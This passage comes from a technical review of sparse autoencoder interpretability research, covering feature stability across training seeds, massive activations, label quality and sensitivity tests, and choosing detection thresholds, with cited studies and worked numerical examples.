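Two features can also activate a third together without either being close to it. Suppose the third feature's encoder and decoder vectors both point along (1, 1, 1) and have length 1, and the feature fires when its value exceeds 1. An earlier feature that writes (1, 0, 0) produces a value of only 0.58. If a second feature adds (0, 1, 0), the value rises to 1.15 and the third feature fires. Removing the second feature's contribution switches it off again, although each of the two features has a cosine of only 0.58 with the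 third.

The scoring behind the 88% figure favours effects that need both features, which a comparison of pairs is likely to miss. The figure also counts triples, so the same update feature and later feature can appear many times with different earlier features. The threshold for a "strong" effect is low for a rare feature. If the standard deviation includes the tokens where the feature is off, a feature that fires at a constant strength on one token in 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 3% of that strength, so a change of 6% would count as strong.

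The Gemma result is weaker. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosines between update and later features included 68% of the strong effects that Droste and colleagues had found. Because they had tested only the highest-ranked triples, they couldn't estimate what share of all of Gemma's strong effects a search by cosine would miss.

#### Close matches that never fire

A decoder vector can point in the right direction even though its feature never fires for the concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this in a toy model with 32 known concepts, 22 of which the model represented well. For each of those 22, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest decoder vector, presented the concept by itself 500 times and checked whether the feature fired. Two of the 22 features never fired in a good SAE, and 17 never fired in a deliberately degraded one.

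The abstract reports the second result as 77% of features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but the detailed results identify only one of the 17 as passing. In a more careful rerun that counted only matches above the threshold, 3 of 18 features in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one never fired. Their cosines ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998.

These five cases arose because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common when matching features to known directions. The toy model had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE had learned one feature for each such direction. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so each of these features fired for one concept in the pair and never for the other. For example, one feature matched concept 1 with a cosine near 1 and fired every time that concept was present. It also matched concept 8, with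 a cosine of −0.9997, but never fired for it. A search that kept the sign would have put this feature at the bottom of concept 8's list.

The same feature was still useful for steering. Ablating it did not change concept 8's output, because the feature was already off, but subtracting its decoder vector raised that output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A feature can therefore be useless for detecting a concept and still provide a good direction for producing it, so the two uses need separate tests.

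Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 with 83 concepts, each defined by eight texts that contained the concept and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a match with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches never fired for its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often such matches fail to fire. The same few features were often the closest match. One was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and four features accounted for 22 of the 83 concepts. Bal leaves the cause open. If a feature is the nearest neighbour of many unrelated directions, finding it near one of them is weak evidence that the two are related.

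### Does the neighbourhood survive retraining?

If an SAE's features depended only on the language model and its data, retraining from a different seed would produce the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

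Only about 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M. When one Pythia SAE was compared with eight others, about 35% of its features still had no counterpart in any of them. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

A feature that doesn't recur may still have a clear meaning. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them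 that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs can't show that features recur with a different seed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often individual features recur. A feature was "stable" if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and "unstable" if it had a match in at most 5%. The table compares types of SAE on the same layer.

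| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

L1 SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activity less well. More training made TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

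Retraining can reveal a failure that can't be seen from the labels. In one experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, yet many of their features still got labels with high detection scores.

Different seeds found unstable features in much the same part of the activation space, so these features were not simply noise. Together they occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones. In artificial data with 100 known features, 80 were spread over 32 dimensions and recurred in nearly every run. The other 20 lay in a single plane and recurred only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can represent a plane in many ways, because three vectors 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in it with non-negative strengths, however the set is rotated within the plane.

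### Crowded features recur more often

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because they reasoned that every run has to find an isolated direction but can divide up a crowded region in many ways.

They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the middle layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of three values of *k*. They called a feature stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other runs, called it unstable if it had a match in neither, and left it out if it had a match in only one. They tried to predict stability from six statistics that can be computed from a single run. The table gives the results for *k* = 64 after a billion tokens of training. A score of 0.5 is chance, and the last column shows how much the combined score falls when each statistic is removed.

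| Statistic | Definition | Score alone | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Mean cosine with the ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Extra error when the feature is set to zero on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean strength | Average activation when the feature fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder length | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
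| Density | Share of tokens on which the feature fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | The constant in the encoder | 0.545 | 0.004 |

All six predictors together scored 0.869. Crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816, and adding density raised the score only to 0.818. In SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, using five seeds instead of three raised the score for crowding from 0.812 to 0.857.

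The result could have been a side effect of geometry, since both crowding and stability depend on cosines. To rule this out, Lim and colleagues rotated the other SAE's whole dictionary at random, which preserves every angle within it but destroys any correspondence with the first SAE. No feature then had a match above 0.7. They labelled the same proportion of features "stable" as before, choosing those with the closest matches, and crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501).

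They suggest two explanations. Crowded regions may contain important concepts that take up part of the dictionary in every run, while isolated features appear only because of a run's particular starting point. Or every run may cover the crowded regions in some way, so that a feature there will always have a neighbour within a cosine of 0.7 in another run, even if the two aren't the same feature.

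The activation correlations count against the second explanation. If matches in crowded regions were just nearby directions, they should fire on different tokens, as neighbours do. Instead, agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, and lowest in the most isolated tenth, at 0.87. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 with both matches also left the prediction score almost unchanged, at 0.872. These results don't prove the first explanation, because nobody measured how important the concepts were.

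The finding is compatible with the results for GPT-2. The space that unstable features occupy in GPT-2 still has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of 768, so features can share it without being close to one another.

The predictor also worked on other models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the scores of predictors trained on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to fit GPT-2. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

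Stability depended heavily on *k*. About 64% of features were stable at *k* = 64 and 56% at *k* = 128, but only 3.4% at *k* = 256. Most features at *k* = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Adjusting the matching threshold for each *k* didn't close the gap either. One possible reason is that the model's activity has only 512 dimensions, so with 256 active features, many different dictionaries may reconstruct it about equally well.

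All the runs used the training data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match. The study also tested whether features recur, not whether they keep the same neighbours. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so if two features each have a match at that threshold, the angle between the matches could differ from the angle between the features by up to about 91 degrees. To test a neighbourhood directly, an analyst would match the feature and its ten nearest neighbours to another run, then count how many of the neighbours' matches are among the ten closest to the feature's match.

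### Does a recurring feature have the same effect?

Two features that fire on the same tokens may still affect the model differently. Lim and colleagues didn't test this, but Li (2026) did so for vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from an autoencoder trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

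The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors. In one setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 still failed.

Li could predict nearly all of these results by comparing what the two features add to the layer where the SAE sits. The relative squared difference there is

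$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the features' co-activation and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. At best, when *r* = *cρ*, this equals 1 − (*cρ*)². It can be as low as a quarter only if *cρ* is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 will therefore fail even if both features fire on exactly the same tokens. The usual threshold for calling features "the same" is too loose for someone who wants to replace one with the other. The formula isn't a complete substitute for the test, since one pair had a difference of only 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output.

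### Massive activations and the most important features

In many models, the features that matter most to the model recur less reliably across runs than live features overall. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by how much ablating them damages the model's predictions. In five of the ten models studied, only 5–11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of all live features.

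The cause is a handful of extremely large values, mostly on a few tokens such as the first. Because of them, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer's activity can lie along a single direction. An SAE could represent this direction with one feature, but it can also use several features whose components in other directions cancel out.

Suppose the direction is (1, 0, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (8, 0, 0). Two features with decoder vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), each at strength 5, do this perfectly. So do (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). If one run learns the first pair and another run the second, the closest features across the runs have a cosine of 0.64, so none of them counts as recurring. Removing either feature also does a lot of damage, because the other feature's sideways part (its 0.6 or −0.6 component) is no longer cancelled. In four models, removing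 only the sideways parts of the top 50 features caused 88–100% of the damage of removing the whole features.

TopK training does not discourage such combinations, but an L1 penalty does, because the strengths of the two features add up to 10, while a single aligned feature would need only 8. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

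The main correction is to remove the dominant direction from the activity before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, a researcher can instead drop every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This excludes at most 4% of live features, after which 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur.

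Neither correction makes the dictionary as a whole much more stable, as between 44% and 68% of all features recur with or without the retraining. They mainly change which features appear important. They also help when interpreting neighbours, because a shared dominant direction can inflate the cosines between unrelated features. Lim and colleagues kept the first token in their data and didn't check whether this affected their results. At that token, the activation vector is 9 times the median length in Pythia-70M and 34 times in GPT-2.

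### Comparing whole dictionaries

One-to-one matching works badly when one SAE has a broad feature and the other has split it in two. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport instead, a method for finding the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another. Each feature gets a weight, which is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. Moving weight from feature *i* in one SAE to feature *j* in the other has a cost of

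$$c_{ij}=2(1-\rho_{ij})$$

per unit, where ρ is their co-activation. The method looks for the cheapest way to move all the weight from the first dictionary to the second, with a small adjustment that spreads the weight more evenly. The total cost measures how different the dictionaries are, and each feature's part of the cost shows where they differ.

If a broad feature splits into two equal halves, half of its weight goes to each. Its co-activation with either half is 0.71, so the cost is 0.59 per unit of weight, even though the two halves together fire exactly where the broad feature did. Splitting alone can therefore account for some of the measured difference between two dictionaries.

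The plan can also show that a match is one-sided. In SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, two features from different seeds both fired mostly on "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's weight. The rest came from other features, so treating the two as the same would miss part of what the second one does.

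Across three other models, features with little activation accounted for a surprisingly large part of the differences between seeds. The least active features had only about a tenth of the total squared activation but contributed 28–40% of these differences, compared with 16–29% for the most active features, which had about half of the activation.

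## Writing a description and testing it

A useful description of a feature states the concept behind its strong activations, what it fires on when it is weak, and how it differs from its nearest neighbours. Examples from across the histogram show the core concept and the weak behaviour, and the list of neighbours provides the contrast. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a description might read:

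> This feature fires strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. Most of its activations are weak and occur on other text, including mentions of similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Alcatraz and the Presidio have separate features nearby.

Anyone can test each part of this description. For example, the words "in several languages" rest on a small experiment by Templeton and colleagues, who took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages and removed any English in parentheses. On every sentence they show, this feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. A description should also name the SAE, the layer and the sample of text.

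### Two labels for one GPT-2 feature

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, has two conflicting labels for feature 15264 of a 24,576-feature SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Using the same method, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "references to the term 'Golden' used in various contexts", and GPT-4o mini labelled it "mentions of the 'Golden Gate' related to landmarks or locations". The feature should fire on "golden retriever" if the broad label is right, but not if the narrow one is.

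The feature fires on 0.025% of the tokens in a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. That is about 790 of 3.1 million tokens, enough to draw a histogram and read examples from every part of it.

The site also lists the ten tokens that the feature makes most likely to come next. They include "Age", "Globe", "Eagles", "Gloves", "rod" and two fragments that could begin "retriever". The list supports the broad label, because most of the tokens continue the word "golden", as in "Golden Globe" or "goldenrod", and "Gate" is only eighth, with a logit weight of 0.73 compared with 0.87 for the top token.

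GPT-2 reads text in order, so when it reaches "Golden", it hasn't yet seen "Gate". A feature that fires on "Golden" can therefore single out the Golden Gate only if earlier text gives a hint, such as a mention of San Francisco. A feature that fires on "Gate" should make "Bridge" more likely, but "Bridge" isn't among the ten tokens.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because logit weights describe what a feature writes, not where it fires. Both labels could even be partly right. If the feature fires most strongly in phrases about the Golden Gate and more weakly in others, GPT-4o mini may simply have described the top of the range. The examples at each strength would distinguish the possibilities:

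| Strong firings | Weak firings | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | Golden Gate | The narrow label |
| Golden Gate | Other phrases with "Golden" | "Golden", strongest for the Golden Gate |
| Many phrases with "Golden" | Many phrases with "Golden" | The broad label |

Neighbouring features for San Francisco or other bridges would support the narrow label, and features for words such as "Silver" would support the broad one. But Bricken and colleagues suggest that features become neighbours partly because they promote similar tokens. If so, the neighbours would partly repeat the evidence from the logit weights.

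Running the model on a few prompts would test the labels more directly. If the broad label is right, the feature should fire on "Golden Gate Park", "a golden retriever" and "the Golden Globe awards". If the narrow label is right, it should fire only on "Golden Gate Park". Adding "The Bay Bridge in San Francisco" and "the price of gold" would check whether the concept is wider than either label. Until someone runs these tests, "the word 'Golden', especially in names" is the better guess.

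### Contrasting prompts

Templeton and colleagues used prompts like these to work out what a feature in their smallest dictionary represents. They began with a short Python function containing a misspelled variable, "rihgt", and the feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onward. Several descriptions fit this one example, so they wrote more prompts to distinguish between them.

| Prompt | Does the feature fire? | Description ruled out |
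|---|---|---|
| Similar bugs in C and Scheme | Yes | Errors in Python only |
| Typos in English prose | No | Typos in general |
| Division by zero, or invalid input to a function | Yes | Typos in code only |

The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. They did not show that it covers every kind, and they suspect that other features represent other errors. "Many kinds of coding error" is therefore a more accurate description than "coding errors".

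A good contrast changes the concept but keeps as much of the wording as possible. The same study describes a feature for addition that fires on the function name "bar" when "bar" adds two numbers but not when it multiplies them. It also fires when "bar" calls another function that does the addition. Since the name is the same each time, the feature can't just be responding to the token. Neighbours are a good source of contrasts, because a prompt about each neighbouring concept tests whether the description is narrow enough.

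Testing a feature on prompts shows where it fires but not how it affects the model. To test its effect, Templeton and colleagues fixed the code-error feature at a high positive value while the model read correct code, and the model made up an error message. When they fixed it at a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. In one variant, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on the details of the prompt. These results justify including the feature's effect on the output in its description.

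#### When a small change switches a feature off

A feature that doesn't fire on a contrasting prompt may be inactive for an unrelated reason. *Beyond a Bag of Features* added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features that fired on the noun alone stopped firing on it when adjectives were added, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share grew with the number of adjectives.

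The cause is unclear. In the main model, Gemma 3 270M, many of the lost features were detectable in earlier layers. On the noun itself, about 80% of these had an encoder value close to zero instead of a strongly negative one, so the adjective seems to have removed whatever activated them, not actively suppressed them. The paper doubts that interference alone could account for so many losses. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed similar losses. (In a TopK SAE some losses are unavoidable, since any newly active feature has to displace another.)

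This makes a feature's failure to fire on a single prompt weak evidence against the description. If an irrelevant change switches off a feature 40% of the time, a test with one prompt has a 40% chance of misleading the tester. With five independent prompts, the chance that irrelevant changes switch it off in all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The prompts should use different nouns and sentence structures, because five rewordings of one sentence are unlikely to be independent. Checking whether the feature fires on other tokens in the phrase also helps, as does recording the encoder's value before the threshold, which shows whether the feature narrowly missed firing. The study tested only adjectives before nouns, so other kinds of edit may have larger or smaller effects.

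### Do neighbours cause the weak firings?

If a feature's weak firings are on unrelated text, a researcher can check whether they come from interference:

1. Sample several hundred weak firings and as many strong ones.
2. List the features whose decoder vectors overlap most with the chosen feature's encoder vector (the highest cross-talk). Add the nearest decoder neighbours.
3. Count how often each listed feature is active on the weak firings, and compare this with its density and with the count for the strong firings.
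4. Subtract the listed feature's contribution from the model's activity and run the encoder again.

Suppose a neighbour fires on 0.2% of tokens and the chosen feature has 7,000 weak firings. By chance, the neighbour would be active on about 14 of them. If it is active on 2,100, the two features are clearly connected, but they may only respond to related topics. The last step, subtracting the neighbour's contribution, distinguishes interference from a shared topic. If the neighbour's activation is 8 and the cross-talk is 0.25, the subtraction lowers the chosen feature's value, before the ReLU or threshold, by 8 × 0.25 = 2. A weak firing of 1.5 would disappear, while one of 3 would fall to 1 and need further explanation.

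Lim and colleagues found that features hardly ever fire together with their nearest decoder neighbour, so cross-talk will probably identify more suspect features than decoder similarity does. A firing that subtraction removes may not be a mistake, and one has to read the text to find out. In absorption, for example, the feature for "short" also supplies "starts with S", so subtracting this narrow feature would remove a real instance of the broader concept.

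### Does the feature fire whenever it should?

None of these tests measures how often the feature fails to activate on ordinary text about its concept. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure because generating text about a concept without bias is difficult. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, so that it fails to activate on many texts that fit the label.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids the second problem by not using a label at all. For each feature, the procedure is:

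1. Collect 15 snippets on which the feature fires, ten from the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger ones. Each includes ten tokens on either side of the one that activates the feature.
2. Ask GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new texts that share whatever the snippets have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE. The sensitivity score is the share on which the feature fires.

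The researchers applied this to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features whose labels had an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. A feature's density and its similarity to its nearest neighbour were almost uncorrelated with its sensitivity (−0.06 and 0.06).

A low score could mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written poor imitations. Human raters checked this by comparing texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. People therefore found the failed imitations nearly as convincing as texts that activated the feature.

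Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in Matryoshka SAEs. A larger dictionary may thus offer more specific features, each less reliable as a detector.

These averages cover only features that provided 15 examples in 2 million tokens and kept firing on at least 90% of their shortened snippets. These requirements excluded 51% of the features tested in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. Features that rarely fire or need a long stretch of context could be much less sensitive.

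Someone studying a single feature can improve on the procedure with little extra work by using more texts. With ten texts, a feature whose true sensitivity is 0.5 can easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, while a hundred texts would give a standard error of about 0.05. The texts should also have a dozen or so tokens before the one meant to activate the feature. In the study, failures were more common when that token came early, which may explain three of the eight zero scores among well-labelled features.

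The test is worth repeating with texts written from the label alone, because comparing the two results can show whether the feature or its label is at fault.

| Texts based on examples | Texts based on the label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually activate it | Usually activate it | The label fits and the feature is sensitive |
| Usually activate it | Rarely activate it | The label is wrong or too broad |
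| Rarely activate it | Rarely activate it | The feature misses much of its concept |
| Rarely activate it | Usually activate it | The imitations missed a trigger that the label names |

The study's preliminary experiments suggest that the labels are often the problem. Adding an automated description to the prompt made the generated texts *less* likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

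### What automatic labellers can use

The choice of examples affects how broad an automatic label is. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the examples with the strongest activations, from a random sample of examples, and from an equal number of examples in each activation decile. The table gives median scores. The embedding score measures how well the label, used as a search query, retrieves passages on which the feature fires.

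| Examples given to the labeller | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| From every decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The average scores are close, but the choice of examples can make a large difference for a single feature. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which had a detection score of 0.74. A sample from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", which scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Random examples led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

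Neither kind of sample is always better, so a labeller should write a label from each and test both. A longer description can draw on both, using the strongest examples to describe the core concept and the lower deciles to write a separate sentence about weak firings.

#### Neighbours as counterexamples

A label can get a high score without being precise if the test passages are too easy. Random passages rarely contain the relevant word, so they are unlikely to show whether a feature responds to "buffer" everywhere or only in chemistry. Paulo and colleagues suggest using the feature's decoder neighbours to find harder counterexamples, and cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish a feature from similar ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* also uses similarity to find sentences that nearly match, which can expose labels that are too broad.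 A passage that activates a neighbour is a counterexample only if it doesn't activate the original feature, so each passage has to be checked.

Labels can also supply difficult cases. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a label from a feature's decoder vector. The model proposes six labels, another model writes four texts from each, and each label's score is the feature's strongest activation on any of its texts. Training then raises the probability of the highest-scoring label relative to one that sounds plausible but whose texts activate the feature less.

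In one example, GPT-5 had labelled a feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. The new labeller proposed that the feature represents film titles containing the word "Hates". A text full of such titles activated it at a strength of 12.4, about four times the maximum that Neuronpedia had recorded.

This method favours labels that describe a feature's strongest activations. When He, Zhao and colleagues let the labeller choose from more candidates, its labels got better at producing strong activations but worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. They describe this as a trade-off between strong activation and breadth of meaning. Their labels would still need a sentence about the feature's weak activations.

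#### Labels that fit more than one feature

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) observes that an accurate label may not identify a feature, because it may also fit many other features. *SAEExplainer* checks for an extreme form of this, in which features with very different decoder vectors get similar labels. The researchers took 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and, for every pair, computed the similarity between the decoder vectors and the similarity between text embeddings of the labels. They counted how many of the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder vectors were also among the 10% with the most similar labels.

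| Labels | Distant pairs with very similar labels | Mean label similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Written by Claude | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 3.74% | 0.383 |

The first figure would be 10% if labels were unrelated to decoder vectors, so the default labels did worse than chance. Two of the default labels were "technical terms related to web development and design" and "technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained labeller described the same features as HTML and CSS elements and as code for setting up databases.

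The check can't detect a label that also fits a close neighbour, such as another of the three base64 features. To test for this, researchers could give a judge the labels of two neighbouring features and a text that activates only one of the features, then ask which label fits. If the judge does no better than 50% over many texts, the labels don't distinguish the features.

#### Second opinions and repeated testing

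Researchers can also find weak labels by comparing them with labels made from different evidence. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also trained a model to label features from their decoder vectors, without showing it any examples of where the features fire. For a feature whose strongest activations were always on the word "forever", the model's label was "forever", while the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". A researcher can use a difference like this, or the one between the two "Golden" labels, to decide which prompts to write next. Agreement between labels is less informative, because the model learned from existing labels and may be imitating them.

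Some systems automate the whole cycle. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations of a feature and repeatedly tests and revises them. So far, it isn't clear that such testing produces better scores. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a forum post, describes an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model. It only matched the scores of Delphi, the standard labelling software from EleutherAI, and human experts using Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than both. Either the extra work adds little, or the scores don't measure what it adds. The second explanation is at least plausible, because detection and fuzzing with random counterexamples would miss much of the improvement from a more precise label.

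### Setting a detection threshold

Someone who wants to use the feature as a detector also needs a threshold, which depends on how costly false alarms and misses are. For the invented feature with five bins of activation strength, the options are:

| Threshold | Firings on topic | On-topic firings kept | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 100% | 7,720 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 85% | 1,070 | 350 |
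| 4 | 89% | 58% | 170 | 950 |
| 6 | 99% | 30% | 10 | 1,590 |

Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4 finds 640 more on-topic firings but adds 160 false alarms, or 0.25 for each additional on-topic firing. Going from 4 to 2 adds 1.5 false alarms for each additional on-topic firing, and removing the threshold adds 19. A threshold of 4 is therefore best if a miss is 0.25 to 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 2 is best if a miss is 1.5 to 19 times as bad. If a miss is more than 19 times as bad, it is best to have no threshold.

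The "misses" in the table are only firings below the threshold, and don't include occurrences of the concept where the feature doesn't fire. If the feature fires on only 80% of the concept's occurrences, a threshold of 4 will catch about 46% of all occurrences (0.8 × 0.58), and no threshold can catch more than 80%.

The on-topic shares also change with the text. Suppose the concept is ten times rarer where the detector will be used, while off-topic firings are as common as before. A threshold of 4 would then give 133 correct alarms and 170 false ones, so only 44% would be correct, compared with 87% at a threshold of 6. The threshold should therefore be chosen using text similar to what the detector will read, and its error rates measured on a separate sample of the same kind. The threshold should also be a fixed strength, not a percentage of the maximum, because the maximum depends on the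 sample size.
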